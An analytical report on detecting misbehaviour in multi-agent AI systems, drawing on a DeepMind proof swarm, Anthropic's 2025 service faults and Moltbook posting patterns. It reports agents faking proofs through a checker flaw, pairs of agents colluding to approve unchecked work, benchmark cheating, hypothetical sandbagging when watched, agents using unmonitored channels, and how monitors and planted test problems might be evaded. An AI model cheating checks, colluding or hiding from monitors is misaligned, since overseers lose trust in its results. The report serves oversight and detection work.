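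| Average gap between accepted proofs | 92 seconds | 48 seconds |
| Share of the 71 problems accepted so far | 52% | 100% |

The press accounts don't give a score for each agent, but the totals put limits on the scores. All 34 fakes came from the 14 cheaters, so the cheaters averaged at least 2.4 accepted proofs each. The other 86 agents had at most 37 accepted proofs between them, an average of no more than 0.43, so at least 49 of them had none.

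The cheaters would also have looked fast. In the first 57 minutes, the swarm used 154 minutes of agent time for each accepted proof (100 agents × 57 minutes ÷ 37 proofs). By the same calculation, the 14 cheaters used 11 minutes per proof over the next 27 minutes. The comparison is rough because some of them started cheating only partway through.

Some of the agents that exposed the flaw would have ranked near the bottom. One stopped working in protest and another left the run, so neither could add to its score. An operator who kept only the best performers would have dropped these agents and kept the ones that cheated.

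### A sudden rise on hard problems

The faster pace alone would have been a weak warning. If 71 accepted proofs were scattered at random over 84 minutes, 34 or more would fall in the last 27 minutes about four times in a thousand. An operator watching hundreds of runs should expect to see that occasionally.

Agents tend to solve the easy problems first, so the pace of solutions should have fallen. The Indian Express's *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* reports that the cheating began when agents reached harder conjectures. A sudden rise in success at that point is much more suspicious than the same rise on easy problems.

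To look for such a rise, an operator needs to know beforehand which problems are hard. The 71 problems came from a collection described in *Formal Conjectures* (2026), where each of the 7,559 statements has a label such as open research problem, solved research problem or textbook exercise. The operator could calculate a separate success rate for each label.

Suppose earlier tests had shown that honest agents solve one in twenty problems as hard as the last 34. The operator would then expect 1.7 solutions from those 34. If the problems were independent, the probability of five or more solutions would be about 2.6%, and of ten or more about 1 in 240,000. At the average pace of the cheating, the tenth fake solution would have arrived about eight minutes after the cheating began, with 24 problems still open.

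Such a rise can still come from real solutions, because AI systems now solve some open problems. An operator who rejected every success on an open problem would therefore reject real discoveries. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the automated prover AlphaProof Nexus settled nine problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, and that a formal proof confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions.

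A problem can also be easier than its label suggests because somebody wrote it down incorrectly. The collection's maintainers have fixed 291 such mistakes, and their inspections of automated provers' results mainly turn up mistakes of this kind. One faulty definition or one good new technique in the shared library could make several problems easy at once. The independence assumption would then fail, and ten solutions would be much less surprising.

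An unexpected rise in the success rate is therefore a reason to read the proofs. In this run that would have been quick, because a one-line proof of a famous conjecture is easy to recognise as suspect.

### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

An operator can avoid most of this ambiguity by including tasks that have no honest solution. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took coding tasks with automatic tests and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. They told the agents to follow the instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating, and the pass rate measured how often agents cheated.

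OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of tasks from real software projects, but on only 2.9% of a similar set of short programming problems. On the software projects, more capable models generally cheated more, though the newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. A high success rate on ordinary tasks therefore doesn't guarantee that a model won't cheat.

A stricter prompt with an explicit ban cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on short problems, but a similar change cut it only from 66% to 54% on the larger software tasks.

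In mathematics, an operator could plant false statements among the real problems. If the checker accepts a proof of one, something is wrong with the checker. Suppose two false statements had been among the unsolved problems at 12:15, making 36 in all, and the cheaters worked through them in random order. The chance that the checker had accepted a proof of at least one false statement would be 48% after ten accepted proofs and 81% after twenty. The cheaters in this run claimed every remaining problem, so they would eventually have claimed both false ones.

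Planted problems work less well if agents recognise them. One agent in the DeepMind run, prover-phi, guessed that the organisers had included the open problems to see whether agents would cheat. It reported the cheaters, but an agent with worse intentions could have avoided the problems it suspected and faked solutions to the rest.

### Complaints from other agents

Agents exposed the cheating during the run. After losing a difficult problem, prover-beta looked up the winning proof in the library and found that it contained no real mathematics. It warned three other agents privately, filed bug reports and stopped work, writing in its research journal that it would prove nothing more until the organisers restored the system's integrity. Another agent, prover-rho, reproduced the flaw in its own test file but didn't submit a fake proof. It posted a warning on the public board, reported the method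 to the organisers and left.

Other agents asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheaters and reopen the problems. Several also proposed fixes, including a separate check that the finished theorem matched the intended one. But the agents couldn't remove fake proofs or reopen problems themselves, and the organisers read the complaints only afterwards.

Complaints can be false. An agent that has just lost a problem has a motive to accuse the winner, and a dishonest operator could file hundreds of complaints from different accounts as easily as it buys ratings. One complaint that someone can reproduce is therefore better evidence than many that nobody can. The useful part of prover-rho's report was the method, which an organiser could have tested in minutes.

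Complaining doesn't prove that an agent is honest either. Clark notes that some agents that cheated, including prover-zeta and prover-iota, also proposed fixes for the flaw. Techno-Science's *Ces agents IA repèrent le piège… puis tombent quand même dedans* describes a separate experiment with 80 agents in which some recognised harmful content and warned their neighbours, but sometimes kept interacting with it themselves.

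Agents may also cheat less if they can report a problem and the report has an effect. Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a faulty task for a human, which ended the task immediately. On one set of software tasks, the cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. In DeepMind's run, by contrast, a complaint did not change the competition.

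### Why message counts are not enough

In a graph of interactions, prover-beta's warnings would appear as three messages to three agents, the same pattern a cheater would leave by sending the method to three others. The cheat also spread through the library, where an agent could learn it without exchanging a message with anyone. Partner concentration would have been no more helpful, because honest agents and cheaters all used the same library.

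The operator could have inferred from a burst of messages after 12:15 that something had happened. To learn more from the log, the operator would have to look at what the recipients did next. The sender had probably shared the cheat if the recipients soon got several hard problems accepted, and had more likely sent a warning if they stopped submitting proofs or filed bug reports. This inference could still be wrong, since a detailed warning also teaches the method to any reader who wants to use it.

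An operator who has the agents' messages could settle most cases by reading them. The Next Web reports that Paglieri and colleagues oppose cutting off communication for this reason. Agents without an official channel may also improvise one that nobody monitors, as OpenAI's agents did on a German wiki.

### When nobody has a reason to complain

Honest agents in the DeepMind run lost problems when others cheated, so they had a reason to object. Two agents that gain from the same violation don't have that reason. Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę* reports on an experiment by Xinrui Shi and Diyi Yang of Stanford University and Yanzhe Zhang of Georgia Tech, in which pairs of agents completed ten tasks in a row and judged each other's work.

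The rules allowed an agent to approve its partner's work only after seeing the complete log. But the logs averaged 5,289 characters and an agent could send at most 1,000 per turn, so it should have rejected the work every time. The pair earned a shared bonus whenever a verdict matched the truth. Because the work was correct 85% to 94% of the time, both agents usually missed the bonus if they followed the rule. Agents colluded in 94% of the sequences, and in 66% of all rounds both agents approved work they had not checked.

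*PROVE* (2026), which studies how to train agents out of this behaviour, reports that task success did not detectably change as the collusion developed. An operator watching success rates would have missed it, and neither partner had a reason to complain. The approval rate would have revealed it immediately, because the correct rate was zero. In an ordinary system, where some approvals are correct, the operator would need to record whether the evidence arrived before each approval.

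### Is the checker to blame?

In DeepMind's run, the fault lay in the checker rather than in the success rate itself. The checker supplied false results, and a better one would have rejected the fakes. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to strict checking, because Lean can verify every step of a proof once the statement is right.

The Next Web reports that Paglieri and colleagues still think the case is more than a bug. They expect repairs to become a contest in which cheating agents are faster and more persistent. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from agents, which cut successful cheating almost to zero but also lowered performance on the original, honest tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance but left other ways to cheat.

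A better checker would make the success rate more accurate, but the operator would still need to find out whether the checker works. The success rate can't show this, because it rises both when agents improve and when they discover a flaw in the checker. The operator can use results on planted false statements and reproducible complaints instead, because neither depends on the checker's verdicts being right.

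### What one run can support

The times and counts come from the first documented run. The Next Web and tbreak report that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, but neither gives the numbers. According to Le Fil IA, the study had not been peer reviewed by mid-September.

A single run is enough to show that a swarm's recorded success can reach 100% after its real progress has stopped, but it is weak evidence of how often agents cheat. The Wilson interval for 14 cheaters out of 100 is about 9% to 22%, but the formula assumes that the agents acted independently, and these agents ran on the same model, read the same library and learned of the flaw from the same discovery. There might have been no cheaters if prover-theta hadn't found the flaw. With a thousand problems instead of 71, many of the 62 unaware agents might have noticed the fakes and had to choose whether to cheat.

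## Degraded service that averages hid: Anthropic's faults of 2025

DeepMind's swarm still had a perfect success rate after its real progress had stopped. An average can also mislead because it may barely move when a few customers get much worse service. This describes what happened in August 2025 to some customers of Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three server faults that made some of Claude's answers worse. Many agents run on Claude, so to an operator these faults could have looked like a partner suddenly becoming unreliable.

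### Three faults at once

The earliest fault was a routing error that sent some ordinary requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers Anthropic was preparing for requests of up to a million tokens (a token is a short piece of text). A separate misconfiguration corrupted some answers, for example by putting Thai or Chinese characters in a reply to an English question. The last fault, in the compiler that translates Anthropic's code for Google's TPU chips, sometimes made Claude drop the most likely next token. An older workaround had hidden this fault until Anthropic removed it, believing the cause was fixed.

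| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 August | The routing error begins and affects about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests |
| 25 August | The misconfiguration starts corrupting answers from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) | New code exposes the compiler fault |
| 29 August | A routine change in how Anthropic spreads traffic sends more requests to the wrong servers |
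| 31 August | In the worst hour, the routing error affects 16% of Sonnet 4 requests |
| 2 September | Anthropic reverses the misconfiguration |
| 4 September | Anthropic deploys a routing fix and reverses the code behind the compiler fault for Haiku 3.5 |
| 12 September | Anthropic reverses that code for Opus 3 as well |
| 16 September | The routing fix reaches all of Anthropic's own platform |

The share of misrouted requests therefore grew twentyfold in under four weeks. It also depended on where customers bought access to Claude, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

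About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some had many, because the routing was "sticky", meaning that a server that had answered one request was likely to get the follow-ups too.

Suppose 1,000 users send 50 requests each, and 400 of the 50,000 requests (0.8%) go wrong. If the errors fall at random, about 331 users have at least one, and those users average 1.2 errors each. If routing is completely sticky, the same 400 errors could fall on just eight users, who get nothing but bad answers. The overall error rate is the same in both cases, and a count of affected users would make the sticky case look much less serious.

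### Why the routine checks missed it

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It did not open an investigation until late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the company did not immediately connect the increase with that day's traffic change.

Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. It concluded that its evaluations were too noisy and did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause.

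The routing error affected so few requests that this alone would have made it hard to find with an ordinary test. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of 500 test questions right. Chance moves that score by up to about 3.5 points in either direction. If 0.8% of the questions (four) went to the wrong servers and Claude got them all wrong, the score would fall by at most 0.8 points. An operator would need nearly 20,000 questions to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall that small.

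Sending the same 500 questions separately to each type of server would have been a much better test, because all 500 answers from the long-context servers would have helped show whether those servers handled short requests noticeably worse. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, partly to catch errors like this one. Those evaluations need to cover each group of servers, since tests routed normally would mostly miss a fault affecting one request in 125.

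Breaking results down by user would also have helped, by showing the repeated failures caused by sticky routing. A breakdown by model would have helped with the compiler fault, because Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 first. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, added Opus 3 to the affected models only on 12 September.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which three unrelated product changes in March and April 2026 each affected a different part of Claude Code's traffic on its own schedule. Users again described very different symptoms, but this time the models and servers were working normally.

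### A one-point drop that is thirty points for some

The same arithmetic applies to an agent that serves other agents. Suppose an agent has 90 partners that each send it 20 jobs a week, and it normally completes 95% of those jobs. Three of the partners then start reaching it through a faulty server.

| | Jobs a week | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three affected partners | 60 | 95% | 65% |
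| Other 87 partners | 1,740 | 95% | 95% |
| All partners | 1,800 | 95% | 94% |

A fall to 94% or lower would happen by chance in about 3% of normal weeks, so the operator would have little reason to investigate. A single affected partner, however, drops from completing 19 out of 20 jobs to 13. An unaffected partner would do that badly in about one week in 29,000. Even if the operator checked all 90 partners every week, chance would produce a result this bad about once every six years.

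Partners with few jobs are harder to check this way, because a partner with two jobs a week whose success rate had fallen to 65% would still have a perfect week 42% of the time. The operator can pool the results of such partners by server, region or software version. The three affected partners share a server, so they would show up together when results are pooled by server.

A group's overall response time can hide a slow server in the same way. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a hypothetical group of database servers whose 95th-percentile delay is 80 milliseconds. For one server that figure is 250 milliseconds, and the agents that depend on it notice the delays even though the group's figure looks fine.

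### Slow decline and the cumulative-sum test

An alarm designed for sudden changes can miss a fault that grows slowly. Nguyen and colleagues used generative AI to draft a catalogue of possible threats, which an expert then reviewed. One hypothetical entry is an agent whose performance declines between evaluations, but never by enough at once to trigger an alarm. If the operator keeps recalculating the baseline from recent results, the baseline falls along with the agent's performance.

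Suppose a group of agents handles 1,600 jobs a day and normally escalates 10% of them to a human reviewer. The escalation rate then rises by 0.2 percentage points every day. An alarm goes off if the day's rate is at least five points above the average of the previous seven days. That average lags only four days behind, so the underlying gap is always 0.8 points. After 50 days the escalation rate has doubled to 20%, and the alarm has probably not gone off.

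A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations from a fixed standard until they become too large to ignore. *Bistable by Construction* traces it to work by Page in 1954. To detect a rise, the operator calculates

$$S_i=\max(0,\;S_{i-1}+x_i-\mu_0-k)$$

where $x_i$ is the latest value, $\mu_0$ is the normal average and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when it exceeds a threshold *h*. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives common settings of half a standard deviation for *k* and four standard deviations for *h*.

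With 1,600 jobs a day, chance gives the escalation rate a standard deviation of 0.75 points. The allowance is therefore 0.375 points and the threshold is 3 points. Ignoring the daily noise, the test would develop like this:

| Day | Escalation rate | Excess over 10.375% | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | −0.175 | 0 |
| 2 | 10.4% | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 10.6% | 0.225 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 10.8% | 0.425 | 0.675 |
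| 5 | 11.0% | 0.625 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 11.2% | 0.825 | 2.125 |
| 7 | 11.4% | 1.025 | 3.15 |

The alarm goes off on day 7, when the rate has risen by only 1.4 points. The same test would give a false alarm about once every 11 months. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations would reduce that to about once every two and a half years but delay the alarm in this example by one day.

An operator who tested each of 90 partners separately would get a false alarm about every four days with the usual threshold. A rising escalation rate can also be a good sign. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), a theoretical study, finds that a system should usually send more work to humans when its reliability drops, as long as the extra work doesn't overwhelm the reviewers.

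Comparing two moving averages is a simpler way to look for gradual change, but it can also miss a steady one. *MOSS* (2026), a monitor for search and recommendation systems, warns when the share of results raising an alert is at least 10 percentage points higher over the past 7 days than over the past 30. With even traffic, the two averages are centred about 11.5 days apart, so a steady rise of 0.8 points a day would separate them by only 9.2 points. The alert rate could climb 24 points in a month without triggering this warning, although MOSS also tracks a quality score that might detect the change.

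CUSUM avoids that problem by keeping its standard fixed, but the standard has to come from a period of good service. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model's accuracy collapsed within the first 20 turns of a conversation, before any detector had a normal period to compare against. Measures of coherence and stability moved in the wrong direction as accuracy fell.

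The settings may not transfer from one group to another either. *KAISEN* (2026) used CUSUM to look for growing gaps in how well medical risk models worked for different groups of patients. In a smaller test on diabetes and sepsis models, it detected four of six simulated declines at every threshold, but a stricter threshold increased the average delay for those four from 1.25 to 5.25 time windows. According to the study, a threshold tuned on one population can perform differently on another with more natural variation. Operators can expect the same with agents, since a partner that sends mixed jobs will have a less stable success rate than one that always sends the same kind.

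According to *Bistable by Construction* (2026), CUSUM subtracts its allowance once per observation, regardless of how much time has passed. An agent that handles a thousand jobs an hour therefore reaches the threshold much sooner than one that handles ten, even if both have declined equally.

### LumiMAS: looking for faults in a team's logs

CUSUM tracks one number at a time, but a monitor can also learn what a normal run of a whole agent team looks like. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. It logs when each agent starts and finishes and every call to a model or tool. Its autoencoder, a neural network, learns to compress and reconstruct the records of normal runs. The system raises an alarm when the autoencoder reconstructs a new run badly, because this means the run differs from those it learned from.

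One version of the detector uses runtime features such as duration, number of tools used and amount of text processed. Another uses the meaning of the agents' text, and a third uses both. When the detector raises an alarm, language-model agents try to classify the fault and find the agent that caused it.

The researchers trained a detector for each of seven applications on more than 2,000 normal runs. They tested each detector on 200 runs, half of them faulty. The faults included invented facts (hallucinations), biased answers and false information planted in an agent's database. In other tests, attackers put malicious instructions in a user's request or on a web page.

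| Fault | Runtime features: caught | Runtime features: false alarms | Combined: caught | Combined: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 64% | 13% | 65% | 12% |
| Bias | 63% | 46% | 65% | 33% |
| Malicious request | 83% | 40% | 84% | 24% |
| Malicious web page | 97% | 9% | 94% | 6% |
| Poisoned database | 80% | 75% | 61% | 65% |

Runtime features worked best against the malicious web page, which sent agents from one deceptive link to the next, making their runs unusual. A false document can take an agent no longer to read than a true one, so these features were almost useless against the poisoned database, where the detector flagged 80% of faulty runs but also 75% of normal ones.

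Across all seven tests, the combined detector caught an average of 77% of faulty runs and flagged 27% of normal ones. If only 1% of an operator's runs were faulty, about one alarm in 35 would be correct. Solomon and colleagues report that the classifying agent cut false alarms by about 60%. About one alarm in 15 would then be correct, provided the agent never dismissed a real fault. The agent tended to mistake deliberate attacks for ordinary hallucinations.

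The tests were also easier than real use in one respect. The researchers set the alarm threshold using a sample in which half the runs had faults, but an operator would rarely have so many labelled examples of the faults it hopes to find. None of the tests involved a gradual decline or a faulty server that affected only some customers. However, the system takes only 0.06 seconds per decision, compared with about 8 seconds for the fastest alternative that used a language model to judge the run.

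*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that runtime data could easily miss. A scheduling agent cancels a patient's appointment before confirming a new one, then finds that no other slot is free. Every call returns a success code, even though the agent made the calls in the wrong order.

Their own detector also reads the agents' messages and actions. It caught all 72 faulty test runs and raised no false alarms on 24 normal ones. These results aren't directly comparable with LumiMAS's because the researchers used different tasks and deliberately altered one decision in each faulty run. With only 24 normal runs, the Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate extends to 14%.

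### Overload, a new version or deliberate underperformance

Customers who notice worse service may suspect the provider of causing it deliberately. Willison (2025), a programmer who follows language models closely, noted that Anthropic's first public notice was a response to accusations that it had degraded Claude to save money. Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The technical detail in its postmortem makes the denial credible, but customers could not have confirmed it from their own success rates and response times.

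Overload, a change of model or version, and deliberate underperformance can all produce slow or poor replies, so an operator needs to know what else changed at the same time to tell them apart.

| Cause | What the decline should follow | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Traffic and the length of the queue | Repeat the same jobs when the server is quiet |
| Changed model or version | The time of a software or configuration change | Run the same jobs on the old and new versions |
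| Deliberate underperformance | Who is asking, what is at stake or whether anyone is watching | Vary these while keeping the server and version the same |

Overload usually affects everyone who shares the server. In another hypothetical case from Nguyen and colleagues, one agent floods a shared service with very long requests, and the delay for all its users rises from 35 to 450 milliseconds. The cause would be visible in the queue, and other customers' delays should fall soon after the flood stops.

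A bad software change should keep causing trouble during quiet hours. The operator cannot find it from the model's name alone, because Anthropic's customers were still using "Sonnet 4" when their requests went to the wrong servers. The log should record the software version, settings and group of servers that produced each reply. Response times alone are a poor guide, since a new version could reply faster by doing less work.

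Deliberate underperformance is the hardest to establish. Nguyen and colleagues suggest, again hypothetically, that an agent might learn to claim that tasks are impossible because using its tools attracts scrutiny. Its operator would see quick replies and a low success rate, which could also mean that the jobs had become too hard. A good test would be to give the agent jobs it has recently completed, sometimes with visible monitoring and sometimes without. A consistent difference in results between the two conditions would be evidence that the agent was holding back.

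The operator could test whether an agent treats some partners worse by submitting identical jobs under different partners' names in random order. The requests must go through the same servers, because with sticky routing, requests under one name could keep reaching a faulty server, which would look like discrimination by the agent.

The operator also needs to repeat each job many times. Anthropic found that the compiler fault could spoil one answer to a prompt and leave the next answer to the same prompt intact. If a fault affects one in ten attempts at a job, an operator who runs the job five times has a 59% chance of missing it, and would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

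## Posting intervals as evidence of who is in control: Moltbook

Anthropic's customers knew which company was answering them, but readers on an open network of agents may not know who is behind a post, because a person can publish anything through an agent's account. An account's posting times may help show whether it is running on a schedule or a person is controlling it.

Moltbook is a Reddit-like discussion site where only AI agents are supposed to post. It opened in late January 2026 and became famous within days because agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion and publishing manifestos against humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts how the security company Wiz then found the site's database open to anyone. The data showed that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have, and that anyone with an agent's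 key could post in its name.

### The wake-up cycle

Moltbook's agents typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. A scheduler called the heartbeat wakes the agent at set intervals. The agent then browses the site, decides whether to post or comment, and sleeps until the next wake-up. An agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, but a person can tell it to post at any moment, which makes the intervals less regular.

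Li measured this with the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean:

$$\mathrm{CoV}=\frac{s}{\bar x}$$

For example, two accounts might each make six posts in 20 hours:

| Gaps between posts (hours) | Mean | Standard deviation | CoV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.2, 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0.2, 9.5, 0.5, 1.3, 8.5 | 4.0 | 4.60 | 1.15 |

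Dividing by the mean makes it possible to compare an account that posts hourly with one that posts daily. An account that posts at completely random times has a CoV of about 1 in the long run.

### What the study found

Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 accounts over two weeks. The calculation used only posts, because an agent can also wake up to answer a comment that mentions it. It covered the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts and excluded the other 82%.

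| CoV | Share of accounts | Li's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 5.9% | Autonomous |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 9.4% | Autonomous |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 29.9% | Unclear |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | 37.8% | Human-influenced |
| Above 2.0 | 16.9% | Human-influenced |

Li also traced six viral themes, including the religion and the manifestos, and found that none began with an account in the autonomous range.

The shares depend heavily on the method. In the first version, five days earlier, Li classed 26.5% of accounts as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced. In the revision, the shares were 15.3% and 54.8%. Li attributes the change to leaving out comments and watching for longer. Short records probably contributed too, since the first version accepted accounts with only three posts. An account that posts at random has a 35% chance of a CoV below 0.5 after three posts, and a 13% chance after five. Some of the accounts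 in the autonomous range may therefore have had no schedule.

### The shutdown as a test

Li had no list of accounts known to be autonomous or human-prompted, so the main check on the method came from an unplanned shutdown. The security breach took Moltbook offline on 31 January. It returned on 3 February with every agent's login key reset, so owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that agents run by people came back first.

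This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 36.9% share matches the classification in the paper's first version, but the revised share is 54.8%, so the contrast may be smaller. The revision also contains the opposite claim, that scheduled agents resumed before human operators did. Because every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, an early return shows that the owner was paying attention, regardless of who decided what the agent posted afterwards.

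The shutdown can also make a regular account look irregular. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, with 39 normal gaps and one 44-hour gap while the site is down, has a CoV of 1.26, which is in the human-influenced range. (Li calls the shutdown 44 hours long, but the start and end times in the paper are 68 hours apart, which would raise the CoV to 1.8.) Li's procedure removes gaps of less than a second but lists no correction for the shutdown. Accounts that posted before it and returned soon afterwards would tend to look irregular regardless of who ran them, which could explain much of the 87.7%.

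Other evidence did not support the classes either. The first version reported that irregular accounts more often had throwaway owners and promotional content, but the revision found no significant link with either. Li acknowledges the lack of known cases and warns that the study, completed in under three weeks, may still contain errors.

### Unattended agents with irregular timing

An agent can follow its schedule exactly and still post irregularly, because it doesn't have to post every time it wakes up. If it posts at a random share *p* of its wake-ups, its long-run CoV is

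$$\sqrt{1-p}$$

The agent therefore has to post at more than three quarters of its wake-ups to keep its CoV below 0.5. If it posts at one wake-up in four, its CoV is 0.87. Some agents have instructions that make such infrequent posting likely. For example, one configuration in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) tells the agent not to post if it is unsure whether the post is necessary, accurate and safe.

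The owner's computer can also make an agent's posting intervals less regular. An agent that posts every four hours but runs on a laptop that is off overnight, leaving one 12-hour gap a day, has a CoV of 0.58. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found that activity on Moltbook peaked during North American and European business hours, and took this as indirect evidence that people ran most agents interactively. Autonomous agents on laptops that are off overnight would produce a similar pattern.

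*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a rebuttal. It studied the 100 most active accounts among those still posting after 40 days. Ninety-nine had irregular timing, yet they were plainly automated. The busiest had made 58,995 posts and comments, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. These agents worked in bursts, which raises the CoV. For example, an agent that wakes every 30 minutes and writes five comments within a few seconds has a CoV of about 2.

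Unlike Li, Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts, set the threshold for irregular timing at 0.7, and chose extremely busy accounts. Their result still shows that irregular timing alone can't establish that a person is in control.

Very fast writing is better evidence of automation. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, identified an agent that posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Nobody could have typed that so quickly, but a person could have told the agent to write comments. Regular timing also leaves open whether a person directed the agent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, topics and posting rules. An agent's timing will look autonomous if its owner orders a daily manifesto once and never touches the agent again, or if the owner writes every post personally and queues them four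 hours apart.

### Four accounts and a 12-second gap

Li used timing differently, to find accounts with a common operator. Four accounts (EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone) had written 131,399 of the 405,707 comments Li collected by 5 February, or 32.4%. That share may not hold for the whole site, since even Li's final dataset contained only 11.6% of the 3.86 million comments posted over the two weeks. In a separate dataset, Zhang and colleagues counted 96,867 comments from the same accounts, about 28% of the total. The count for each account differs between the two datasets, but the four accounts dominated both.

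At least two of the four accounts commented on each of 877 posts. The median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and 75.6% of the gaps were under a minute. Li concluded that one person ran all four accounts with a script.

The gaps between the four accounts' comments should be compared with those expected from unrelated accounts. The four accounts took about 12 minutes on average to comment on a new post. If two unrelated accounts each commented after a random, exponentially distributed delay with that average, only 8% of their gaps would be under a minute. The observed 75.6% is far higher. But a 12-minute average could also come from many instant comments and a few very late ones. Fast comments are common on Moltbook, where Zhang and colleagues found a median of 16 seconds before a post's first comment. If two unrelated bots both respond within a minute, their comments will always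 be less than a minute apart. To rule out this explanation, an analyst would need the full distribution of delays and the gaps between other busy accounts on the same posts.

The rest of the evidence makes coordination more likely. Of the four accounts' comments with usable timestamps, 99.8% were posted on 5 February. Between 97% and 99% of their targets had fewer than ten upvotes, compared with about 60% for other commenters. Zhang and colleagues' list of the site's highest-scoring posts includes one each from SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan. All three posts urged agents towards "awakening" or autonomy and scored above 585,000.

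Li also found evidence against a single operator. Comments from each of the four accounts were more varied than those from a typical account, which suggests either several operators or one who deliberately varied the prompts. The accounts suddenly disappeared after 5 February, but Li's abstract links this to action by the platform, which could have stopped unrelated spammers at the same time. Common control is the most likely explanation, but the data can't show whether one person or a small group sharing a script ran the accounts.

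*MoltGraph* (2026), which introduces a dataset for detecting coordinated agents on Moltbook, found that 98.33% of coordinated episodes lasted less than a day. An operator looking for coordinated groups would therefore need to check short periods.

### Shared schedules and random delays

Unrelated agents can also be active at the same times because they use the same software. Zhang and colleagues divided time into ten-minute windows and measured each pair's overlap as the number of windows in which both agents were active, divided by the number in which at least one was. The overlap was above 50% for 160 pairs, and the highest was 95%.

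Suppose two unrelated agents each post exactly every 30 minutes, starting at random times. Their posts have a one-in-three chance of always falling in the same ten-minute windows, which would be an overlap of 100%. With a four-hour cycle the chance is one in 24, so among a thousand such agents, about 20,800 unrelated pairs would match perfectly. If the scheduler runs every agent on the hour, all the pairs match.

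Identical text can also have an innocent explanation. Zhang and colleagues found the same message posted 2,411 times under 136 names and attributed it to a coordinated operation. But the message was a command for minting a crypto token, so unrelated owners who wanted the token might well have posted the same text.

An operator who controls several accounts can avoid a timing test by delaying their comments. If the operator delays each of two accounts' comments by a random time of up to an hour, only about 3% of the gaps between them will be under a minute. However, the comments will no longer be among the first on a new post. The same delay would do little to disguise a regular schedule, since adding up to an hour at random to each post on a four-hour cycle raises the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the intervals only to 0.10.

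Any threshold also depends on the software's settings, which can change. Li describes a minimum of four hours between wake-ups on Moltbook, while Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a default of 30 minutes. They found six changes to the site's instructions to agents in 40 days. After one of these, a March redesign of the heartbeat file, daily posts fell by half. An operator who didn't know about the redesign could easily have mistaken the drop for thousands of agents acting together.

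Li suggests testing the method on agents when it is known who controls them. A researcher could run some agents unattended and prompt others by hand, using the same software and instructions, and see how much the two groups' CoVs overlap. The researcher could then use those results to set thresholds with a known false-positive rate.

### How rarely agents reply to one another

To recognise unusual contact between agents, an operator needs to know what ordinary contact looks like. On Moltbook there is very little of it:

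| | Li | Zhang and colleagues | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 14 days | 9 days | 40 days |
| Posts with no comments | | 55.1% | 59.6% |
| Comments made directly on a post | 93.8% | 88.8% | |
| Contacts that the other agent returned | 1.09% | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| Median time to first comment | | 16 seconds | 55 seconds |

Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 22% to 60% of contacts on human platforms are returned. They also found that 91.4% of authors whose posts received comments never commented in their own threads.

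*Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) placed its own agents on Moltbook with tasks for others to join. Even when the task was as simple as continuing a count, most posts got no reply.

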